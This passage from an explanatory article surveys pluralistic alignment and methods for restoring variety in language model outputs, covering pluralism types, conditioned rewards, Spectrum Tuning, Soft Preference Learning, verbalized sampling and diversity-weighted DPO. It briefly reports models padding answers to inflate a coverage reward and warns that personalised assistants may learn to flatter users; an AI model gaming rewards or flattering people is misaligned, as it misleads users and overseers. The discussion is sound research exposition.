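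The image results are harder to explain as unreliability, because nearly all the errors favor pretty or cheerful images. One likely reason is that the image reward models were trained on preferences to judge, whereas OLMo-2 and Zephyr were trained on preferences to write and then used as judges. If so, there is more reason to suspect a similar bias in text reward models than in chatbots asked for their opinions. How developers select the preference data may matter as much as the training. For HPSv3, annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to take part, and the developers kept only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This filtering would have removed most minority preferences, such as a liking for blurred photographs or angry faces, before training began.

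## Pluralistic alignment as a remedy

Pluralistic alignment is based on the assumption that people often disagree because they want different things, and it aims for models that can serve all of them. Developers who discard the comparisons on which annotators disagree are instead treating disagreement as noise. Researchers have proposed three forms of pluralistic alignment, which can require conflicting responses to the same request. Methods exist for all three, and some work fairly well on questions of opinion, but there is much less evidence that they help with taste.

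### Three ways to handle disagreement

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define the three forms:

- **Overton pluralism** means giving every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public accepts at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.
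- **Steerable pluralism** means answering from a requested perspective, such as a religion or a school of philosophy.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as the members of a chosen population would give it.

Suppose that 70% of a population think eating meat is acceptable, 25% think it depends on how the animals lived, and 5% think it is wrong (invented figures).

| Form | "Is it wrong to eat meat?" | "Write a poem about time" |
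|---|---|---|
| Overton | One answer that explains all three positions | Several poems of different kinds |
| Steerable | A Buddhist's answer, if the user asks for one | A plain, unrhymed poem, if the user asks for one |
| Distributional | One position per answer, in the ratio 70 : 25 : 5 | One poem per answer, with each kind as common as it is in the population |

The three forms of pluralism differ most in how they treat a position held by 5% of people. An Overton model includes it in every answer, while a distributional model gives it in one answer out of twenty. A steerable model gives it whenever a user asks for it and perhaps never otherwise. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions.

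Overton pluralism is also harder to apply to poems. An answer about meat can contain three positions and still be good, but a poem that is part sonnet and part nursery rhyme probably isn't. The definition does allow a set of separate responses, so an assistant could satisfy it by offering several poems.

Distributional pluralism is defined by the answers a population would give, which makes it ambiguous for tasks like writing a poem. Most people would write a clumsy poem about time, and developers are unlikely to want a model to match those. They would instead have to match the distribution of poems that readers prefer, which requires different data.

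Ordinary assistants may already be partly pluralistic. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that Overton pluralism is compatible with current training because long chatbot answers usually include a few perspectives. But Sorensen and colleagues warn that people tend to prefer assertive answers, so a model trained on those preferences may learn to pick a side.

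### Rewarding an answer for covering more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to present several views without being prompted to. Their data came from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations, each with a list of relevant moral perspectives. They removed near-duplicates and made sure each situation had at least five distinct perspectives.

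During training, the model writes a list of perspectives and then a readable summary. An embedding model compares the list with the reference perspectives. Two perspectives match only if each is the other's closest match and they are similar enough, so one vague sentence can't get credit for several views. An answer earns up to 1.5 points for the share of reference perspectives it matches, up to 0.3 for listing perspectives that differ from each other, and up to 0.2 for following the format.

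Without the small bonus for distinct perspectives, the answers kept getting longer, which Fu and colleagues interpret as padding to raise the coverage score. But when they gave distinctness the same weight as coverage, one model's coverage score fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five reference perspectives.

Fu and colleagues scored the models' answers with a classifier that estimates how likely a reference perspective is to follow from an answer. Qwen3-8B averaged 27.3 when a prompt asked it for several views and 47.2 after training, with no such prompt. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, averaged 39.2 with the prompt. This test drew on the same dataset as the training, which favors the trained model. On a separate benchmark of social and political questions, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.441, while the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428, up from 0.337 with prompting alone. The training therefore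 also helped on new questions, bringing the smaller model close to GPT-5.4.

Fu and colleagues call the reference perspectives human, but a GPT model wrote them and people then reviewed them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may lean toward the values of majority groups. A view that the GPT model didn't generate earns no reward for coverage, so the small model mostly learns to cover the views that a larger model generated.

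The reward also does not encourage variation between answers. Every listed perspective has to follow the same sentence template, and the model earns the most reward by listing the same complete set each time. This kind of training could therefore put more views into each answer while making the answers more alike.

### A reward for each kind of reader

A conditioned reward model takes a description of the user or group as input, along with the prompt and the answer. This description may be a label, a record of earlier choices, or a list of numbers learned from those choices.

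Suppose 60% of readers belong to a camp that prefers "time is a river" to "time is a thief" by 90 to 10, and the other 40% belong to a camp that prefers the thief by 85 to 15. Overall, readers prefer the river by 60 to 40, so an ordinary reward model scores it about 0.4 higher for everyone. A reward model conditioned on the camp scores the river 2.2 higher for the first camp and 1.7 lower for the second. With β at 0.1, the optimal model then gives each camp its favorite more than 99.99% of the time.

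Conditioning fixes the neglect of the minority but not the repetition. Someone who prefers the thief metaphor and asks for ten metaphors will get ten thief metaphors. A model's outputs become more varied across users but may become less varied for each user.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, describes several ways to learn such differences. In one, group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), the model chooses a belief and then writes an answer that fits it. GDPO trains the model to choose each belief as often as it occurs in the group, and applies a version of DPO to the answers for each belief. This requires data labeled with the belief each answer expresses. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) notes that GDPO's developers concede that many real preference datasets lack these labels.

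Sometimes one answer has to serve everyone, as with the text on a public monument. A developer who has a separate reward for each group must then decide how to combine them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a family of formulas with an adjustable dislike of inequality, *a*:

$$W = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-a}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-a}}$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the value of the answer to group *i*. When *a* is 0, the formula gives the average, and as *a* grows it approaches the value to the worst-off group. In the earlier example, each of three groups values its favorite style at 10 and the others at 0. Suppose they all value the compromise at 2. Any of the distinctive styles then has a higher average value than the compromise (3.3 versus 2), but the compromise has a higher value to the worst-off group (2 versus 0). Trying to be fair to the worst-off group can therefore lead back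 to bland writing. The formula also requires values on a common scale, which pairwise choices don't provide.

Wu and Bodhwani stress that a model can change its answer in response to a group label without representing the group any better. If told that a user is Brazilian, it may just move toward a stereotype. They recommend measuring the distance between the model's answers and the group's real answers, with and without the label. If the label helps, the distance should shrink. They also advise including questions on which groups hardly differ, to detect models that produce false differences.

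### Training on the whole spread of answers

Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international survey questions with people's answers to the same questions. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same proportions. Post-training made the models less representative, increasing their distance from American respondents from 0.36–0.43 for the base models to 0.41–0.56 for the post-trained models. American and Japanese respondents were 0.26 apart, so even the base models were less like Americans than the Japanese respondents were.

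A direct remedy is to train on the proportions themselves. If 60% of people choose the river and 40% the thief, and the model gives the river a probability of *q*, the training loss is

$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when *q* is exactly 0.6. It rises to 1.58 when *q* is 0.98, the optimal share under preference training at β = 0.1, so this objective does not reward the model for exaggerating a majority.

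Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried this on a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, using about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen in training. This is the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the answer options are. Choosing the best single temperature for all the questions reduced the distance only to 0.17.

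Jo next trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. Across eight topics, including religion, gender and technology, training on one nearly always improved the match on another. The largest gains were between related topics. For example, training on questions about politics or COVID greatly improved the match on questions about trust in institutions.

Open-ended answers were harder. Jo also trained the model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as "Besides books, name something people read." Before training, the model gave none of the public's answers to about 30% of the questions. After training, this fell to 20% on new questions, but the proportions in which the model gave each answer were still far from the public's.

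The side effects are a reason for caution about using this method for creative writing. After the *Family Feud* training, about one in three of the model's short stories broke off early, and more of the stories were about a girl in a village than before. Its jokes often had a setup but no punchline, although it told more kinds of joke. Jo attributes the shorter outputs to training on very short answers. A larger model might have fewer of these problems, but matching a population on one task doesn't guarantee variety on another.

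*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader version of the idea. It compiles more than 90 tasks, many of which involve predicting one person's answers. Each training example is a description followed by many answers from the same source, in random order. The model has only the description when it predicts the first answer, so its best prediction is the whole spread of likely answers. As it sees more answers, it can narrow its predictions to that source. The same training therefore teaches a model both to match a population and to adapt to an individual.

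The Spectrum Tuning study tested three model families on seven new datasets, for 21 comparisons. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning matched the target proportions better than the base models in 10 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The developers' ordinary instruction-tuned versions did worse than the base models in 20 of the 21. Two of the datasets concern culture, one about books and the other about films. On the books dataset, the divergence from the target was 0.063 for the Gemma base model, 0.328 for its instruction-tuned version and 0.051 after Spectrum Tuning. On the films dataset, Spectrum Tuning only equaled the base model.

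These models generally did worse than instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability and often ignored requirements such as "in five words", so they are not ready to use as assistants. The results on books and films also come from predicting answers about existing works, not from creating new works.

### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues stay within preference training and change the penalty. Instead of using β both to keep answers varied and to hold the model close to the reference model, they give each job its own setting:

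$$\text{average reward} + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *H*(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, and *H*(π, π<sub>ref</sub>) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Setting α equal to β gives back the standard penalty. Slocum and colleagues call the method Soft Preference Learning. If a share *p* of raters prefer A to B, the best solution is now

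$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose the reference model writes the river nine times as often as the thief, and readers prefer the river 60 to 40. With the standard penalty, setting β to 1 avoids exaggerating the readers' preference, but the fine-tuned model keeps all of the reference model's bias toward the river and writes it 93% of the time. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, it writes the river 65% of the time, close to the readers' split.

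Separate settings don't distinguish a minority taste from a bad answer, however, so setting α to 1 brings back occasional bad answers, such as the worksheet, along with minority tastes, such as the thief. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell at high settings, possibly because of random errors in the preference data, and that values of α between the standard one and 1 gave the best results.

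The ratio α/β works like a temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, so a single odd token can derail the rest of the answer. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the DPO model's stories about a doctor turned into fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning narrows the gaps in probability between complete answers without changing their order.

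In chat experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Slocum and colleagues paired three measures of quality with three of variety. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs, and on six it beat every sampling method they tried. On the hardest grade-school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts each, it outperformed standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. Standard DPO was best on easy and medium problems. On factual multiple-choice questions, the confidence of models trained with the new method also tracked their accuracy better.

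Those are gains in variety, problem solving and statistical calibration. The theory predicts that at α = 1 the model's answers will match raters' preferences in proportion, but these experiments did not test that against a real group of people.

Dierking and colleagues propose setting the proportions directly. The developer chooses a target share for each perspective, a model judge estimates which perspective each answer expresses, and training penalizes departures from the target. At the optimum, answers within a perspective keep the relative odds that RLHF would give them. Each perspective's share becomes proportional to

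$$(\text{share under RLHF})^{1-w} \times (\text{target share})^{w}$$

where *w* depends on the strength of the penalty. If RLHF alone would give a 98–2 split and the target is 60–40, a *w* of 0.5 gives about 90–10. A preliminary test on a small Llama model worked as intended. Reward training moved the answers toward one side of one value dimension, while the spread on another dimension moved closer to its target.

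### When a model can no longer take the other side

Personalizing a finished assistant through instructions works only if the assistant can still adopt views that its training disfavored. Dierking and colleagues tested whether it can. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as collectivism versus individualism or flexibility versus planning. They trained 12 copies of each model, one toward each end of six dimensions, and kept about half of the questions for testing.

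The team measured three things. The default is how often the model picks the trained side when the prompt takes no side. Steerability is the share of questions on which the model follows instructions to answer from either side. Recognition is the share on which it can correctly say which answer expresses which side. These are the averages for Llama 3.1:

| Measure | Before training | After SFT toward one side | After further training on recognition |
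|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes which answer fits which side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The results were nearly as extreme for questions about work and family, which the team had left out of training. So the model had learned to favor a value, not just to repeat particular answers.

With RLHF, the default also moved toward the trained side, and a weaker penalty moved it further. The model picked that side 57% of the time when the penalty weight β was 0.1 and 91% of the time when it was 0.01. Disagreement among raters didn't always limit this shift. At the weakest penalty, with a reward model trained on labels split 75–25, the model picked the trained side 93% of the time, about as often as with unanimous labels. With a 55–45 split, it did so 70% of the time. Steerability fell during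 training at every penalty strength, and also with DPO.

The near-total loss of steerability applies only to choosing between two supplied answers. When the models answered in their own words, a judge rated how well they followed instructions on a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 means the answer ignored the instruction. The rating for instructions to take the untrained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12 after SFT, so the models could still argue for that side. RLHF did more damage, lowering the average rating for both sides to between 4.3 and 5.5, but the loss depended on how long training lasted, not on how weak the penalty was.

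Further training on recognition questions largely repaired the loss and mostly left the default in place. This suggests a developer could choose a firm default and still keep the model adaptable. Part of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts. Some of the repaired models also wrote many malformed answers.

The experiment is deliberately one-sided, while companies train assistants on many goals at once, but released models show a milder version of the problem. "Spectrum Tuning" (Sorensen and colleagues) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks that require adapting to examples. Instruction tuning lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary ability tests that also included examples, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons.

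Accuracy sometimes fell only slightly even when the models became badly overconfident. When Gemma predicted a person's answers to a values survey from their other answers, the base model was right 42.1% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 40.4%. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 1.5 to 22.3 percentage points. An assistant like that would predict a user's taste about as well as before, but with far too much confidence.

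### Objections to pluralism

Distributional pluralism matches a model's outputs to a population's spread of preferences, but that spread may not suit any individual member. When each reader gets a single answer, this is worse than following the majority. If 60% of readers prefer the river and 40% the thief, a model that always writes the river gives 60% of readers their favorite, while a model that matches the spread gives only 52% of readers their favorite on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

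A model that matches the spread of readers' preferences does better when people see several answers. With three tries each, 88% of readers get their favorite at least once from this model, while a model that always gives the most popular answer stays at 60%. Matching the spread also makes sense for simulating a survey or keeping millions of texts from converging.

A model can match a population's overall answers exactly and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal groups, one of which chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall rate of 50%. The remedy is to check each group separately, although there is less data for smaller groups.

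An assistant that follows Overton pluralism by listing every view may be as dull as one that always gives the same view. It can also give fringe positions more credit than they deserve. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they note that language models are poor at this. A list of views helps someone who is still deciding, for example between treatments for chronic pain. It is the wrong form for a persuasive essay, which needs one view argued well.

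Tailoring an assistant to one person could lead it to flatter or isolate them. A reward model trained on one person's choices learns whatever wins that person's approval, which might include agreement and praise. Wu and Bodhwani caution that engaging with an answer isn't the same as endorsing it. Raters in the Community Alignment data showed little preference for agreeable answers as a group, but some individuals may still reward flattery. The risk seems smaller if the assistant adapts its style but not its account of the facts, and if users can see and change what it has inferred about them.

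Isolation is harder to avoid because it follows from the mathematics of the two camps. A reader who gets only thief metaphors has no chance to discover that they like anything else. Soft Preference Learning would reduce the problem by keeping some spread in each user's answers, but some of those answers would suit the user less well.

Finally, someone has to choose the reference population. For a general assistant such as ChatGPT, it could be the users, a country or the whole world, and Sorensen and colleagues leave the question open. The choice of categories also matters, because, as Wu and Bodhwani observe, if every perspective has equal weight, splitting one into two increases its influence even if nobody's views change. The best defense of pluralistic methods is that ordinary preference training already has a reference population, such as InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors, and pluralistic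 methods at least force developers to name theirs, which makes the choice easier to criticize but doesn't settle who should make it.

### From values to taste

Most of these methods depend on resources that exist for values but not for taste. Surveys such as the World Values Survey have established dimensions, fixed answer options and thousands of respondents. Poems have no comparable set of options, and Sorensen and colleagues note that many open-ended requests lack data on how often people would give each response. Marco and colleagues built reader models from 17 features of stories, which suggests that useful dimensions of taste could be found, but researchers would still need many readers to judge the same texts.

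Steerable pluralism is the easiest kind to apply to aesthetic taste, because a user can ask for a plain, unrhymed poem without a population survey. Learning a person's taste from their choices is harder. On matched pairs of creative texts, standard reward models picked the one people preferred only slightly more often than chance. Conditioning the models on the individual reader would help if they fail because they average over different tastes, but not if they can't detect the qualities readers respond to.

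An assistant could apply Overton pluralism to poems by offering a few that differ in kind. Fu and colleagues' method wouldn't transfer directly, because it needs a list of reference perspectives for every prompt, and nobody can list all the reasonable poems about time. The target shares that Dierking and colleagues propose look easier to adapt. A developer could specify a mix of styles and use the reward model to select the best poem within each. This would reduce competition between styles, but it would require a judge that can identify styles reliably. So far, the team has tested the method only on cultural values.

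*LIVS* (2025) describes a project that fine-tuned an image model with DPO, using a community's preferences about pictures of public spaces on several criteria. About half of the comparisons came out neutral. *LIVS* attributes this to persistent conflicts over what local people want, though it could also mean that many raters saw little difference between the pictures. Either way, representing varied tastes in images may require far more comparisons than finding out what most people like.

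## Restoring variety by prompting and by training

Pluralistic methods need data on who prefers what. Other remedies don't need this data and are meant only to make a model's answers less alike. A user can change the prompt, and a developer can give unusual but good examples more weight in training. Both approaches raise the standard measures of variety, although part of the gain is in wording and small details, and neither determines how varied a model's answers should be.

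### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who trace some of the narrowing to typicality bias, also propose a remedy that needs no training. They call it verbalized sampling, and it works like this:

1. The prompt asks for five answers instead of one, each with a probability, and tells the model to sample them at random from the full range of possible answers.
2. The user, or a program, draws one of the five, either evenly or according to the stated probabilities. Someone who wants several answers can keep them all.
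3. For more answers, the user repeats the request. Thirty jokes take six requests.

The idea is that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to any request, but what is typical depends on the request. If a user asks for one metaphor about time, the typical reply is a river. If the user asks for five metaphors with their probabilities, the typical reply is a list of different metaphors. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below a limit, such as 10%. Variety increased as Zhang and colleagues lowered that limit.

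They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt. The average embedding distance between answers was 1.6 to 2.1 times as large as with ordinary prompts. For a story beginning "Without a goodbye," their examples from ordinary prompting all open with the disappearance of a woman named Elara, whose side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, one story is about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses during a song.

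People noticed the difference too. For each kind of writing, 30 annotators rated 90 pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement comes from asking for a list, and the probabilities add little. For stories it's the reverse.

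*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that asking for probabilities matters much, at least for questions with many short correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 93% of the possible ones if the user's message asked for them all, and 87% if the message also asked for probabilities. Moving the instruction to the system prompt, where developers set a model's general behavior, made a bigger difference, lowering coverage to 76% without probabilities and 78% with them.

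The effect on quality is mixed. A model judge rated the poems about as highly as poems from ordinary prompts, but Zhang and colleagues also report that the standard version of the method lowers quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Two variants raised quality in the larger models, one where the model reasons first and one where it adds five more answers at each turn. These ratings are weak evidence because model judges are poor at predicting which creative texts people choose.

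Testing variety with mathematics problems avoids the need for a judge of prose. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition problems, trained three small models on the results, and measured the small models' accuracy on standard tests. Average accuracy was 32.8% without this training, 30.6% with problems from ordinary prompts, 34.3% with problems from lists, and 36.1% with problems from verbalized sampling. Training on the more varied problems therefore improved accuracy, while training on the repetitive ones from ordinary prompts lowered it.

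### Hidden or erased

Some prompts bring out answers that a model otherwise rarely gives, so training can't have erased those answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports an extreme example. Llama 3.3 70B named only two different destinations in 300 separate requests for a single air travel destination, but it named 35 when asked once for a whole distribution. The comparison shows that the model had more than two destinations available, though not that its stated probabilities are realistic.

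Zhang and colleagues also tested verbalized sampling on poems written by the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training. The base model's variety score was 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while with verbalized sampling it stayed at around 30% throughout. After DPO, the model retained 24% of the base model's variety with ordinary prompts and 67% with verbalized sampling.

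These figures suggest that DPO mostly hid variety that was still there, since the right prompt removed nearly all of DPO's effect. The gap between 45 and 30 was already present after SFT, and the prompt didn't close it. That gap may be variety the model has lost, or it may reflect the base model's off-topic output, which isn't worth restoring.

A model writing five poems in a single reply can avoid repeating itself because the earlier poems are in its context, whereas a base model sampled five separate times has no access to its earlier poems. Verbalized sampling could therefore reach 67% of the base model's variety without recovering the poems that the base model would have written.

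Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing how people use a finished model. But they tested only one such change, which was to make the reasoning model answer without reasoning. They never asked for several answers at once, so their experiment doesn't conflict with the results for verbalized sampling. They may still be right if "addressed" means fully repaired, but a prompt can clearly recover a good deal of the lost variety.

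*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) supports the weaker version of the claim. The study compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" from base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A language model labeled each story's main character, location, genre and five other features. Asking the instruction-tuned models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one conversation, made their stories more varied, but never as varied as the base models'.

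Larger base models produced more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models generally produced less varied stories. Large models may therefore have more hidden variety to recover, which could explain why Zhang and colleagues found that they gained 1.5 to 2 times as much from verbalized sampling as small models did.

Further training can restore some abilities that prompting cannot. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favor one side of a cultural value and found that, when steering them to the other side failed, the models had mostly lost the ability to take it. On most of the questions where steering failed, the models also failed to recognize which answer belonged to which side. In only a small share of cases did they recognize the answer but still not give it. Recognition training later restored most of the lost ability, so it must not have been completely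 erased.

Even when a fine-tuned model can still produce varied answers, users have to know to ask for them. Someone who requests one metaphor about time still gets a comparison to a river. Changing that default requires changing the training.

### Giving rare good stories more weight

In ordinary DPO, every pair of answers counts equally. If most of the preferred stories for a prompt are alike, the model mostly learns to write that kind of story. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight δ, which measures how unusual the preferred answer is.

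The weight δ is the average embedding distance between an answer and all the others for the same prompt, adjusted so that the least unusual answer gets 0 and the average weight is 1. Only the preferred answer's weight is used, so an unusual story that loses its comparisons gets no benefit from being unusual.

Suppose a prompt has four metaphors, three about rivers that are 0.1 apart and one about a thief that is 0.4 from each river metaphor. The average distance from the others is 0.2 for each river metaphor and 0.4 for the thief metaphor. Shifting and rescaling these averages gives weights of 0, 0, 0 and 4. The model then learns strongly from any pair in which the thief metaphor is preferred and nothing from pairs in which a river metaphor is preferred, however good the river metaphor is.

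Chung and colleagues applied the method to stories from a Reddit forum where many people answer the same writing prompt. Readers' upvotes determined which story in each pair was preferred. The team trained 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, using versions of the weight for meaning, style and both. They then generated four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts and scored quality with a reward model trained to predict upvotes.

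GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 all scored high on quality and low on variety. The human stories scored lower on quality but were far more varied. The best weighted model, a Llama, was nearly as varied as the human stories in meaning and slightly less varied in style. Its quality score was almost as high as the best commercial model's.

Much of this probably comes from the data, since even the models trained with ordinary DPO on the Reddit stories were more varied than GPT-4o was when asked to avoid its earlier stories. Karouzos and colleagues also suspect that broader training data can delay the loss of variety but not prevent it, because both Olmo 3 routes that included SFT ended with about the same low variety. But other models wrote most of the answers in the SFT data for those routes, and stories by many different people seem to preserve variety better.

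The human ratings are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Five of the study's own authors compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them, and they read only summaries of the stories.

| Comparison | Weighted model chosen | Other model chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Best story, against GPT-4o | 68% | 24% |
| More varied, against GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |
| Best story, against ordinary DPO | 50% | 34% |
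| More varied, against ordinary DPO | 62% | 26% |

Only the comparison with ordinary DPO isolates the effect of the weighting. In that comparison, the difference in quality could be due to chance, and the raters barely agreed with each other about variety (0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Summaries also can't show whether the prose is good.

Some of the variety may also come from stories that don't follow the prompt. For the line "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now", the summaries of GPT-4o's stories describe a nervous new manager and three nervous new or future kings. Two of the four summaries of the weighted model's stories don't mention a ruler. They describe a couple sheltering from a storm and a child who meets spirits while diving. The other two are about a president who can't bring himself to kill and a young bear prince who becomes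 king.

The method also needs many answers per prompt. When Chung and colleagues limited the data to four answers per prompt, quality fell, and they suspected that weights of zero were the cause. Raising the smallest weights to 0.1, or choosing better winning stories, fixed the problem but reduced variety somewhat.

Most preference datasets have few answers per prompt, so other teams generate varied answers themselves. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) take answers from the base model and have the instruction-tuned model rewrite them. They remove unsafe or irrelevant results and build DPO pairs that favor answers unlike the ones already collected.

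### Diverse without being short

Training for variety can accidentally reward brevity too. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) found that shorter stories tend to score higher both on entropy, a common measure of variety, and on the reward model they used for quality. They also tested DivPO, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer rare good answers to common bad ones. The preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, so a model trained on those pairs would learn brevity along with variety.

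Their own method, Diverse-NS, controls for length. A model writes a five-sentence story that includes three given words, then redrafts it under instructions to avoid repetition. The redraft becomes the preferred answer and the first draft the rejected one. A pair qualifies only if the redraft has higher entropy and quality than its first draft, scores above the median first draft on quality, and differs in length from its first draft by no more than five words. The team kept the 3,000 pairs with the largest gains in entropy out of 200,000. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them took about two hours on one graphics card.

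The results are modest. When the Llama model invented 100 people, the number of different home cities rose from 33 to 42, compared with 31 after DivPO. For the smaller of two Olmo models, the number of cities fell from 31 to 27. The semantic variety score for stories rose by less than 1% in all three models. Deshpande and colleagues write that Llama's quality score rose above the original model's, but their figures show a slight fall, from 0.145 to 0.141. The reward model that gave these scores had also helped to select the training stories, and no human readers rated the results.

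### Shallow and deep variety

A story about a lighthouse and a story about a moon base are very different by most measures, even if both open with a description of the weather and end in quiet acceptance. Differences in names, settings and wording are shallow compared with differences in how a story works. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, tests for two deeper patterns, the emotional arc of a story and the type of opening. Both still narrowed under a training method designed to preserve variety. The paper tentatively suggests that the model exploits preferences implicit in the training signal, and that training then amplifies them. If raters slightly favor hopeful endings, for example, a bonus for unusual wording does not stop hopeful endings from dominating.

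In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variety in mathematics problems and in comments on students' essays. For mathematics, they compared problems written by six models with 1,477 problems from a published school curriculum. They sorted the problems by what the student has to do, such as compute a value, construct a graph, or find the mistake in someone's reasoning. About 49% of the human-written problems required a computation, compared with 81% of the models'. Computing and constructing together made up 96% of the models' problems. The researchers prompted the models for a "practice problem" with a single main activity, which may have encouraged computation.

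Tan and colleagues then tried verbalized sampling and negatively correlated sampling, the method used to build the Community Alignment dataset. Across both kinds of teaching material, the two leading commercial models' overlap in wording fell by 34% and their embedding similarity by 28%. The four open models' wording didn't become significantly more varied.

Some of the commercial models' improvement was superficial. Between a quarter and a half of the improvement in the wording of mathematics problems disappeared when Tan and colleagues replaced names, numbers and variables with placeholders. Gemini 3.5 Flash's problems became as varied as the human ones by embedding similarity, but across the models, problems that required students to analyze reasoning or connect two representations remained almost as rare as before. The share of computation problems did fall from 81% to 64%, about halfway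 to the human figure.

Training did less to vary the kinds of problem the models wrote. Tan and colleagues trained two small models on human-written problems, once with SFT and once with DPO, which used the human problem as the preferred answer and a model's problem as the rejected one. Embedding similarity fell by 16 to 21% across the two tasks, but 96% of the mathematics problems still required computing or constructing something. One model also became unreliable, with only 76% of its problems solvable after DPO. After SFT, the models' essay comments contained more questions but relied on stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?"

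Springer and colleagues try to protect deep variety directly. In their method, annotation-anchored training, each pretraining document begins with a short description of its contents, such as its topic, the main action and the people in it. The model learns to write the description first and then the text. During SFT, it learns how to write a good answer for a given description, but the training skips the description itself, so the model's choice of what to write about should stay as it was. With *z* for the description, the aim is

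$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_z R(z)\; Q(\text{answer} \mid z)$$

where *R* comes from pretraining and *Q* from SFT. Asked for a story, the model might first choose a departure in a family drama, then write it with the polish it learned later.

On stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model in the variety of features that readers would notice, such as location and genre. But the method requires a developer to annotate documents before pretraining, so it can't restore variety to a model that has already been pretrained. The tests also used SFT alone, and preference training that scores the whole output could still teach the model to choose the same few descriptions.

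### How much variety is right

All of these methods treat more variety as better, but a model can also be too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with a specified group of people. They use the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. Their score is

$$R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})}, \qquad C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

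If 60% of people choose the river and 40% choose the thief, two people's choices match 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). If a model writes the river 98% of the time, two of its answers match 96% of the time, so *R* is 1.85 and the model is too uniform. A model that draws evenly from ten metaphors gives matching answers 10% of the time, so *R* is 0.19 and the model is too varied for this group.

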